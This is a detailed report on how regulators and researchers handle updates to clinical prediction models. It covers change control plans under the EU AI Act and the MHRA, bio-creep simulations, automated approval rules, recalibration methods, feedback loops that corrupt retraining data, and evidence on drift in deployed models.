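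### Europe and Great Britain

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

It is unclear how this will work for medical devices. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about a planned change. The older Medical Devices Regulation, which also covers clinical AI, has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification". Under that regulation, manufacturers handle changes mainly through their quality systems and their notified body, the organisation that certifies the device. A planned retraining could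 therefore be exempt under the AI Act and still need the notified body's agreement.

In Great Britain, PCCPs have no basis in law yet. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), supports their use and published guiding principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes the agency's guidance as still high-level and not yet put into practice. Under the present rules, even a limited change may lead to a reassessment.

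The UK may make planned updates easier to approve. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which heard from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the Commission's view that AI models need "ongoing upkeep and timely updating" and that the current framework makes this difficult. The Commission wants the MHRA to create clear mechanisms for managing and authorising changes in advance, as a PCCP does.

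The Commission also proposes staged authorisation for new models, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, by healthcare providers that have shown they are ready, and would gain fuller authorisation based on its record there. A PCCP relies on tests before release, while staged authorisation also uses evidence from real patients before the model's use expands. The Commission presents the scheme for new models, but it could be combined with a PCCP so that a large update also starts under close supervision and tight limits. The Commission's proposals are only recommendations. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a cross-government response will follow at a later date.

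### Deciding which changes are significant

Any system of advance approval must separate changes that a plan can cover from changes that need a fresh review. In February 2026 the MHRA brought together regulators, clinicians, manufacturers and researchers to try out a draft flowchart for making this distinction. The MHRA stresses that the delegates' views are not its policy.

The flowchart begins with the intended purpose, which is the manufacturer's formal statement of what the device does, for whom and in what setting. Delegates agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably be a significant change, and most thought the same about giving lay users a tool designed for professionals. This test works badly when the original statement is vague. If a manufacturer has declared its device suitable for "all patients", it can argue that using the device on a new group does not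 change its purpose, even if the training data included hardly anyone from that group.

The next stage covers the product and the model. Adding training data from a population for which the manufacturer has already validated the model might not be a significant change, but adding data to support a new population usually would be. Delegates warned against judging a change by its technical size. For example, moving a decimal point on the display is a trivial edit for a programmer, but it could lead a clinician to misread a result. They also thought a change was more likely to be significant if it reduced human oversight.

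One of the most useful rules the workshop's delegates proposed is that a change shouldn't qualify for a PCCP if nobody can adequately monitor its effects. The reasoning is fairly strong, because a regulator that gives up its review of each update needs another way to find out that an update went wrong. For example, a hospital that never learns which of its patients had the disease can't tell whether a retrained model misses more of them. The delegates did not settle how much monitoring is enough, so for now the rule excludes changes that clearly fail this test and leaves the rest to judgement.

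The last stage is to assess the change's impact and match the regulator's response to it, from a full reassessment to a targeted review or something lighter. Delegates agreed that a change moving the device into a higher risk class should always get a formal reassessment. Beyond that, some wanted the regulator involved in most changes, while others thought even significant ones could have a light review.

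The workshop then tried PCCPs on actual products, including a language model that summarises patient notes and DeepX AI's Dermosight, which helps clinicians to triage skin lesions photographed in pharmacies. British datasets contain few images of darker skin, so Dermosight may do worse for patients with darker skin. DeepX wanted a plan that would let it retrain the model as better data became available. That seems a good use of a PCCP, since the manufacturer knows about the weakness in advance and can set a test for the improvement. But reliable performance in every group may need ten times as much data as Britain has. The company would then need images from abroad or synthetic ones, and regulators haven't decided whether they would accept either. Synthetic images can also amplify existing bias in the data.

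Eye2Gene, which is still a research tool, analyses retinal scans together with genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. Its developers would like to add new genes as researchers link them to these diseases. Delegates could not agree whether adding a gene is a planned improvement or a new intended use. They did agree that a gene needs reassessment if the original plan didn't specify it or if the pre-release evidence doesn't support it. Gathering evidence is the harder problem, because each clinic sees few patients with such a disease and a genetic test may take a long time to confirm a diagnosis. Requiring large prospective studies would in effect rule out most additions.

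### How small changes add up

The main objection to advance approval is that a series of acceptable changes can have an unacceptable result. Suppose the plan for the sepsis alert contained only a relative test, which allowed each new version to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last. The manufacturer might accept a small loss in return for fewer false alerts. Three updates could each pass the test while lowering sensitivity from 80% to 78%, then 76%, then 74%, which is below the hospital's requirement of 75%. An absolute minimum of 75% would stop the third update, but after the first two the alert would already be detecting 40 fewer cases a year, and nobody would have decided that this loss was acceptable.

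Statisticians know the problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the previous one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated how this might happen when software updates are approved automatically. They think the risk is greater for software than for drugs because a company can change software quickly and easily.

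In the simulations, a new version was acceptable if it was better on either sensitivity or specificity and at most 5 points worse on the other. A hypothetical manufacturer proposed only updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update looks reasonable on its own, but after two updates both measures are 1.25 points lower than at the start. When the test compared each proposal with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% over about nine updates.

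The obvious remedy is to compare every new version with the first one. In the same simulation, sensitivity then fell by less than a point. With a 2-point margin, the sepsis alert's sensitivity could never drop below 78%, however many updates there were.

US law already applies this idea in the 510(k) pathway, where a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate has a PCCP, the FDA requires a comparison with the version it authorised before any changes under the plan. A new product therefore can't qualify by matching a rival whose performance has gradually declined. However, the rule only covers comparisons between products. Whether successive versions of one product are compared with a fixed reference depends on that product's own plan. Fibresolve had fixed targets for overall accuracy, but its performance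 in subgroups was compared with that of the previous version. If later updates are assessed in the same way, performance in a subgroup could gradually decline while overall accuracy stays on target.

### The limits of a fixed reference

Comparing every update with the first version protects patients from a model worse than the original, but not from losing later improvements. Feng and colleagues also simulated a manufacturer whose models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between decline and recovery. The first version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so nearly every later version beat it. Sensitivity ended at 74.9% when updates were compared with the first version, but stayed at about 80% when they were compared with the last approved version.

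Feng and colleagues therefore compare each proposal with every version approved so far. They also limit the expected number of mistaken approvals across a series of tests. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that submits twenty of them will get one through on average. This stricter policy did well in both simulations, with a final sensitivity of 77.8% in one and 79.9% in the other.

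Like full review, the strict policy can delay improvements. When the simulated manufacturer kept proposing much better models, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the strict policy and 79.0% if every update went straight into use. By the end, sensitivity was almost the same under both approaches.

The results were worse when the patients changed over time, so that a version that looked better one month could look worse the next. The strict policy finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the first version, left alone, would have had 77.3%. These were harsh conditions, because every proposed version was worse on average than the one it would replace. But changing patients are one of the main reasons to update a model, and the tests gave the least protection in this case. Feng and colleagues advise manufacturers not to use their method unless the ranking of versions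 is reasonably stable.

### AEGIS, an attempt to automate the decisions

Some researchers have tried to turn these principles into software. In *AEGIS* (2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues describe a system that retrains a model as new data arrive and applies a fixed set of rules to each new version. It uses a test set that never changes and two references, the first approved version and the most recent one. A new version gets one of four decisions:

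- **Reject**, if it falls below a minimum level of safety.
- **Clinical review**, if it is close to that minimum or has slipped too far below the first approved version.
- **Conditional approval**, with extra monitoring, if the incoming data have drifted somewhat or there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
- **Approve**, if none of these applies.

The system can separately raise an alarm about the version already in use. This matters most when the system also rejects an update, because the hospital then has a failing model and no replacement.

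Afdideh and colleagues tested the rules on a sepsis model, using records of 20,336 intensive-care patients. They kept a fifth of the records as a fixed test set. The minimum sensitivity was 65%, and any version more than 1.5 points below the first version was supposed to go to clinical review. The first five updates used ordinary data and passed easily. They designed the next five to trigger the different decisions possible under the rules.

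| Version | Data added | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | None | 72.3% | 93.3% | Approve |
| Update 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | Conditional approval |
| Update 7 | Ordinary data | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review |
| Update 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | Approve, with alarm |
| Update 9 | Ordinary data | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve |
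| Update 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and labels | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject, with alarm |

The rules caught the disastrous update, but two of the approvals are questionable. Update 8 was 2.6 points less sensitive than the first version, so by the stated rule it should have gone to clinical review, as update 7 did with a smaller loss. Its approval looks like an error in how Afdideh and colleagues applied their own rule, though they present it as a success because the alarm about the old version went off while the new one remained available. Readers can spot this because they published every figure, which is a reason to require manufacturers to do the same.

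Update 9 met the rules, but the share of patients without sepsis who set off the alert rose from 6.7% to 14.4%. In the invented hospital, that would raise weekly alerts from about 38 to 68, above the limit of 60. AEGIS allowed the update because the comparison with the first version covered only sensitivity, and the minimum for specificity was only 60%. The thresholds were illustrative, and a real manufacturer would have to derive its own from a hazard analysis. Still, the example shows that a plan can easily protect one requirement but not another.

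The tolerance of 1.5 points is also too small for the test set to measure reliably. If sepsis was as common in the test set as in the first training data, the set contained about 360 cases, and 1.5 points is a difference of about five patients, which chance could easily produce. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals instead of simple cut-offs for small samples, but they considered 4,067 patients enough to do without them, even though sensitivity is calculated only from the patients with sepsis.

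In their other trial, of software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, the test set became outdated, as the Eye2Gene delegates had feared. The fixed test set contained 200 patients scanned after treatment, but partway through the trial the researchers began to add scans from before surgery. Update 7 scored 0.742 on the fixed set, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the experts' outlines. AEGIS rejected all five later updates because they scored between 0.698 and 0.723. On the new scans from before surgery, scores rose from 0.892 for update 7 to 0.931 for update 11. A clinic that mainly sees patients before surgery might have been better off with one of the rejected versions.

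A manufacturer can reduce this problem by comparing each new version of the model with the first one on up-to-date data. Because the first version is frozen, the manufacturer can still run it on data from this year's patients. The workshop delegates pointed out that a new test set may raise its own regulatory questions, since it changes the standard that the regulator agreed to. A manufacturer could also choose data that favour its latest version, so someone else should approve the new set.

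Small updates can also add up to a change that no accuracy test detects. Delegates at the MHRA workshop worried that a series of small adjustments to how software words its output, or to where it appears in the clinician's routine, could gradually lead clinicians to rely less on their own judgement. They wanted each plan to track successive updates together and to set in advance the point at which their combined effect requires a reassessment. Feng and colleagues suggest a scheme that is simpler to run, in which experts do a full analysis every couple of years and the manufacturer uses the automatic tests in between.

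## The case for frequent or continuous updating

Even under a predetermined plan, a model stays frozen between releases, perhaps for a year at a time. Supporters of more frequent updating think these intervals carry their own risk. They argue that because medicine keeps changing, a hospital that leaves its model alone is choosing to accept an error that will probably grow. They think risk management should focus on how the whole system behaves over time, whether or not the model's parameters change.

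Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, a reply to the FDA's 2019 proposal. They wrote that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks of medical AI, such as drift and instability, which can also affect frozen models. They wanted regulators to ask whether a model is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly, and therefore to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes. Their argument weakens the case for holding back updates if freezing a model leaves the main risks in place, though it doesn't quite call for constant updates.

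Jean Feng, who led the 2019 simulations of bio-creep, and her colleagues distinguish two kinds of updating in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips et al., 2022). In reactive updating, a hospital changes the model only after monitoring finds a problem, while in continual updating it makes regular changes even if nothing seems wrong. Continual updating can improve a model as well as maintain it, and it reduces the number of patients who encounter a version that has stopped working. They want hospitals to set up permanent units for this work, but they concede that the methods are "still nascent" and that real updates had mostly been one-off repairs.

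Later supporters make a similar case. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, warn of "knowledge staleness", in which a model applies outdated diagnostic criteria or misses a new disease, and they call for systems that can correct their own decline. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) say that updating with new data is necessary but may introduce new risks. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, complains that new data go unused while a model is locked, but favours predetermined plans as the remedy. These writers want checks as well as updates, so they disagree with supporters of advance approval mainly about how often to update and how much of the checking to leave to software.

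### From a new intercept to learning from every patient

The smallest methods leave the model alone and correct its output. If the model predicts a probability p_old, logistic recalibration replaces it with p_new:

log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = a + b × log(p_old / (1 − p_old))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. The intercept, a, shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. It corrects a model that predicts too much or too little risk overall, often because the condition has become rarer or more common. The slope, b, corrects predictions that are too extreme (b below 1) or not extreme enough (b above 1). A perfectly calibrated model would have a = 0 and b = 1, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains. Statisticians can estimate the intercept alone or both parameters, using recent patients with known outcomes.

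| Original prediction | New intercept only (a = −0.69, b = 1) | New slope only (a = 0, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 19% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% | 67% |

The new intercept halves everyone's odds, while the new slope pulls all predictions towards 50%. Neither changes the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same, and recalibration can't fix a model that ranks patients badly. Recalibration can still change patients' care. If the invented sepsis alert had a threshold of 15%, a patient with an original prediction of 20% would no longer trigger it after the intercept changed. The hospital would need to recount its alerts and missed cases after even this small update.

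Recalibration often achieves much of the benefit of updating. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compares updating methods for a model that predicts the outcome of early pregnancies, using the Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where lower is better). The original model scored 0.172 in later patients. A new intercept reduced the score to 0.165, a new intercept and slope to 0.158, and refitting to 0.157. Adding a predictor reduced it to 0.150. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* found that a new intercept worked almost as well as full recalibration for a model of survival in COVID-19 patients. That system checked the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones and updated only if its calibration error exceeded a set limit.

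Retraining can improve the ranking too, but it needs more data. Feng and colleagues (2022) point out that complex updates can cope with complex changes but are also more likely to fit noise. The invented hospital sees 250 sepsis cases a quarter, about 25 of them in immunosuppressed patients, so a model retrained every quarter on local data alone could easily pick up chance patterns in those 25 cases. More frequent retraining doesn't necessarily help. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, quarterly and half-yearly schedules gave almost identical accuracy.

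A continually learning model changes after each new case or small batch, as soon as the outcomes are known. In a 2022 comparison, Feng and colleagues rate the performance guarantees as strong for one-off updates and medium for frequent recalibration. They warn that continual learning in general may offer weak guarantees or none. Even the strong guarantees assume that new patients keep coming from the same population, and drift violates that assumption.

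### A limit on the harm from updating

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, tried to provide a guarantee that holds under drift. Their method adds a small, adjustable layer on top of the clinical model. After each patient's outcome is known, the system uses Bayes' theorem to update the layer. The updates start from a prior, a set of initial beliefs about the right correction, which favours the original model. A wider prior lets the system adapt faster, but it also lets a few unexpected outcomes distort the predictions more.

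The guarantee uses a penalty called log loss, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what happened. A patient who develops the disease after a prediction of 90% adds 0.1 to the total, and one who develops it after a prediction of 10% adds 2.3. "Type I regret" is the average extra penalty from updating instead of keeping the original model. "Type II regret" is the average extra penalty compared with the best series of corrections chosen in hindsight. Freezing the model makes Type I regret zero but can make Type II regret very large.

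For the simpler version of the method, the upper limit on Type I regret is of the order of

(d / T) × log(1 + T / d)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and T is the number of patients. The possible average harm therefore shrinks as patients accumulate and grows with each added parameter. Developers can lower the limit further by narrowing the prior. In most of their tests, Feng and colleagues chose a prior that kept it to 5% of the original model's initial loss. The limit holds however the patients change and however bad the underlying model becomes, as long as the layer can return to the original model's predictions. Since the comparison is always with the original, small losses can't accumulate without limit as they do in bio-creep, at least on average.

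A variant assumes that the right correction changes from time to time. It can follow drift more closely, but its limit contains an extra term that doesn't shrink as the number of patients grows. In practice the two versions performed about equally well, and Feng and colleagues recommend the simpler one for most purposes.

They tested both on 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system between 2012 and 2020, predicting which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Diagnoses became less common over the period, so the frozen model overstated the risk. On a calibration index where zero is perfect, it averaged 1.53, compared with 0.69 for the simpler version and 0.45 for the variant. Recalibration hardly changed the AUROC, as expected. The AUROC rose from 0.904 to about 0.925 when the layer combined the original model with one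 retrained on all earlier admissions after every 270 new ones. Retraining without the layer gave nearly the same AUROC, but calibration was worse and there was no guarantee.

The frozen model was a rather weak baseline because it was trained on only 2,500 admissions, 92 of them with the disease. Some of the improvement in AUROC probably came from training on much more data and would have appeared even if nothing in the hospital had changed.

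In a simulation, Feng and colleagues also paired the layer with a deliberately unreliable model, which suddenly began to retrain on only the latest 30 patients. Performance dropped at first, then recovered as the layer shifted weight away from the unreliable model. The layer's average AUROC over the whole period was 0.658, compared with 0.624 for the frozen model. Patients seen during the drop would still have received the worse predictions, and Feng and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the average over time, not every moment.

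The guarantee also doesn't cover every group of patients. In another simulation, where one group made up 20% of patients, ordinary recalibration improved calibration for both groups but left the smaller group much worse calibrated than the larger one. A layer that took group membership into account narrowed the gap. The smaller group's calibration index improved from 0.59 to 0.50 (lower is better), while the larger group's worsened from 0.18 to 0.23. To guarantee a limit for each group, a hospital would have to run a separate layer for each, and a layer for immunosuppressed sepsis patients would learn slowly from 100 patients a year. The limit is also on log loss, which a hospital can't easily translate into its requirements for sensitivity and weekly alerts. For models with many adjustable parameters, the limit becomes too loose to be useful.

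### Learning, potential and retention

When a model is updated in steps and the test patients change along with it, a better score may only mean that the new patients are easier. Burgon and colleagues at the FDA propose three measures to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the patients. Suppose the old version of the sepsis alert had an AUROC of 0.80 on last year's patients and 0.74 on this year's, and the new version scores 0.70 on last year's and 0.79 on this year's.

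| Measure | Calculation | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | New version minus old version, both on the new patients | 0.79 − 0.74 = 0.05 |
| Potential | Old version on the old patients minus old version on the new patients | 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 |
| Retention | New version on earlier test sets, as a weighted average | 0.70 |

The update recovered most of the performance lost on the new year's harder patients, although comparing each version on its own year's patients (0.80, then 0.79) would suggest that it had slightly harmed the model. But the new version does much worse on last year's patients than the old one did, which matters if similar patients still come to the hospital. When there are several earlier test sets, retention gives more weight to recent ones. In Burgon and colleagues' version, each test set counts about 61% as much as the next more recent one.

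The researchers tested measures of learning, potential and retention on a model that classified X-rays, in three experiments with an initial version and a series of updates. Each version used 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing. When one population gradually replaced another, learning kept pace with potential and retention stayed fairly stable. When the researchers froze all but the last layer of the network, retention remained stable, but learning never reached potential and performance declined. This is a warning about the partial retraining that Picardi and colleagues hope will reduce assurance work, because limiting how much a model can change also limits how much it can adapt.

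The third experiment introduced two new populations in quicker succession. Potential jumped each time a new population arrived, and the best overall performance came at the step with the lowest potential. That high score was due more to an easier set of test patients than to the update. All three experiments used equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, so they can't show how the measures would change if the disease became more common.

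### Forgetting earlier patients

Low retention is a sign of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. Guan and colleagues note that this harms future patients who resemble the earlier ones, and that patients with rare conditions or from small groups may be harmed first. If the sepsis alert were retrained each month on that month's admissions, each round of training would include only about eight immunosuppressed cases.

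Developers can mix old cases into the new training data, penalise large changes to the parameters or freeze the most important parts of the model, but each of these remedies slows adaptation. Feng and colleagues observe that a model that trains on all past data may fail to follow a real change in medicine. They advise developers to replay the whole updating procedure on old records to see how much history the model needs.

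A continually learning model can also acquire a new error after its release. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes a model that rated patients with asthma and pneumonia as at low risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, presumably because hospitals treated such patients more intensively, but using it to withhold care would have endangered them. Researchers can find such an error in a frozen model before it reaches patients, but if a model learns the error during use, somebody has to notice it then. For reasons like this, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* favours periodic updates, as the NHS breast screening guidance does.

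### When a model changes its own training data

Treatment affects outcomes, so a model that influences treatment also influences the records used to train its next version. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients to simulate a case in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction now looks correct in the record, so retraining reinforces the mistake.

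In the simulation, a model updated every year outperformed one frozen on the earliest data, as long as its predictions had no effect on outcomes. When the updated model's false predictions of death came true and entered the training data, the frozen model did better. The damage did not always show in the AUROC, which stayed steady in a test with repeated updates while the false positive rate kept climbing from an initial 20%. Retraining on only the past year's data, which had worked well in earlier research on drift, was one of the worst options.

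Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, examined what makes this worse. Models declined faster when the threshold allowed 19% false positives than when it allowed 9%, and at a high error rate, complex networks deteriorated more than simple ones. Updating more often made little difference if developers kept all the old data, but it did more harm if developers discarded it. Sophisticated methods for finding the corrupted records mostly failed, and leaving out every patient the model had flagged from the retraining data worked best. Shadow running can't reveal the problem, because nobody acts on the predictions.

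These were worst cases, in which every false prediction of death came true. A false sepsis alert can't cause sepsis, but it can prompt doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics. If the hospital's definition of sepsis relies on those orders, the patient can then be recorded as having sepsis.

An accurate prediction can also corrupt the data used for retraining. If a correct alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record, and a model retrained on that record may underestimate the risk for similar patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) showed that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment can leave the new score miscalibrated for this reason. In 2023 Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect with about 130,000 critical-care admissions at two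 American health systems. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A model could also corrupt the data for other models, a problem described in Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

Evidence from a working system is more reassuring. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital of deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. The alerts' observed effect was closest to a scenario in which an alert saves the patient 10% of the time. At that level, contaminated data reduced AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses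 accumulated. AUC may not capture all of the damage, since it stayed steady in the 2020 simulation while false positives rose. A more effective alert would also contaminate more data.

Colacci and colleagues suggest excluding patients who had an alert but no bad outcome from the retraining data, because the alert may have saved them. That could help, but most of those alerts may have been false alarms, and a model retrained without its false alarms may overstate risk. The right remedy also depends on how alerts affect outcomes. In the palliative-care case, the suspect records are those of flagged patients who died.

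This objection applies to annual retraining under a predetermined plan as well as to continuous learning, but continuous learning leaves less time to examine new data before they affect patients. A hospital could keep some of the data free of the model's influence by withholding predictions for a random sample of patients, but this raises an ethical problem if the predictions help. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how, under certain conditions, data from an earlier randomised trial can bound the effect that an updated model would have on patients, even though the trial never included that model. Someone would have to check these conditions for each new version, which is feasible for a model updated twice a year but much harder for one that changes after every patient.

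## Whether frozen models degrade and whether updates help

Supporters of frequent updating assume that a frozen model gets worse with time and that new data will improve it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and their results depend a good deal on what they measured. Predicted probabilities often become unreliable within a few years, while the ranking of patients tends to stay accurate much longer. Updates usually improve measured performance on the patients they were meant for, but some of the best-known failures of clinical models had little to do with the model's age.

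### Older studies of ageing models

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them, unchanged, on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

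Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% in those years, so a model that kept predicting the old average would overstate the risk by about a quarter. The patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. The models may therefore have predicted more injuries while the true number fell.

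Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend. A surgical unit where 5% of patients died at the end of the period would have looked better than expected, although its death rate was well above average.

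EuroSCORE already overestimated the risk of death by more than a third at the start of the study, so not all of the final error came from change during those ten years.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets and found that model quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. This much-quoted figure isn't a rate for clinical AI. Fifteen of the datasets concerned flight delays, eleven share prices and two the weather in Basel. The other four came from a hospital, but the models predicted how long outpatients would wait for an examination, not whether they were ill.

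Vela and colleagues trained each model on a year of data, tested it at a random later date and repeated this 20,000 times. They chose data without abrupt changes. Some models stayed accurate for years, including one for patient waiting times whose data did drift. Others worked well for a year and then failed suddenly. A hospital can't assume that any one type of model will last. On one of the study's datasets, a neural network broke down while a simple regression stayed accurate, but *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* reports that neural networks and random forests lost less calibration than regressions in the Veterans Affairs data.

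### Models that fit badly from the first day

Most of the evidence against the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which often appears in arguments for updating, concerns where hospitals used it. Tuttle and colleagues note that independent tests of that version produced AUROCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, which also found that performance varied by hospital. The model's age can't explain differences between hospitals that used the same model in the same years.

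In 2021, Wong and colleagues measured a rise in Epic's alerts when COVID-19 arrived. This is better evidence of change over time because the rise happened at the same hospitals within weeks. But the study didn't measure accuracy, and alerts may have risen because the patients who still came to hospital were sicker. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* advises hospitals to treat a surge as a reason to check the model's accuracy, and the figures don't support much more than that.

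A model can perform badly at a new site because it has learned patterns specific to the old one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched patients on scanner and order priority, it dropped to 0.52, which is hardly better than guessing. A model like this could fail on its first day at another hospital, or years later at its own hospital when someone replaces the scanner.

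However, a model can score lower at a new site without being faulty if the patients there are more alike and so harder to rank. In a review of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of that fall to the new patients being more alike, and retraining would not reverse that part.

A hospital needs to know how a model performed when it was new there to separate a bad fit from ageing. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented sepsis alert reported a sensitivity of 88%, the hospital measured 80% in the first three months, and two years later it measured 76%. The alert is now 12 points below the advertised figure, but only 4 of those points are due to ageing. A hospital that measured nothing in the first three months would probably attribute all 12 to ageing.

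### Recent studies of clinical models

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four AI systems in one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. Their parameters, inputs and thresholds stayed the same, and all four systems got worse. The calibration slope, which should be 1, falls when predictions become too extreme.

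| System | AUROC in validation | AUROC after month 6 | Slope in validation | Slope in first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MRI scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

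In the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration worsened within months, while the AUROC barely changed until later. In the scan-based system, the ranking of patients worsened more than calibration did.

Kopanitsa also found that calibration was worse in months when more of the model's inputs were missing or late, for example because a laboratory result was pending or a nurse had not yet completed a form. Measures of this kind explained 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, while measures of the make-up of the patient population explained only 5% to 7%.

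These are associations at one organisation, and Kopanitsa does not identify the systems, so nobody else can compare the findings with other hospitals' experience of them. Some of the decline may have causes other than ageing. The average slope was already 0.08 lower in the first three months, which may reflect the move from validation data to live use. Staff also acted on the predictions, which may have made the models look overconfident. But the slopes kept falling after the sixth month in all four systems, which a poor start can't explain.

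Other models have held up better. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the Epic model silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, so it couldn't influence care. They had trained it on the system's own patients from the first five months of 2023. The model was between nine and fifteen months old when it scored 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, and the researchers found no drift from week to week. This is good evidence that a locally trained model can last a year, though the weekly check measured only how well the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest. Davis and colleagues' kidney models would probably have passed that kind of check while their calibration declined.

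In the same study, the model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis the researchers used. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore see a larger shift in AUROC than most studies of drift have found, even with the same model and the same patients. Comparisons of sepsis models across years can mislead if the definition has changed.

The evidence over longer periods is mixed. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients admitted to intensive care in Hong Kong's public hospitals in 2018. A model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.85, and one trained on patients from 2017 had 0.88. A model trained on patients from 2013 did slightly better than both. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models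 that predicted deaths stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually declined. They also describe a study of British heart surgery between 2012 and 2019 that found strong evidence of decline in all five models it tested.

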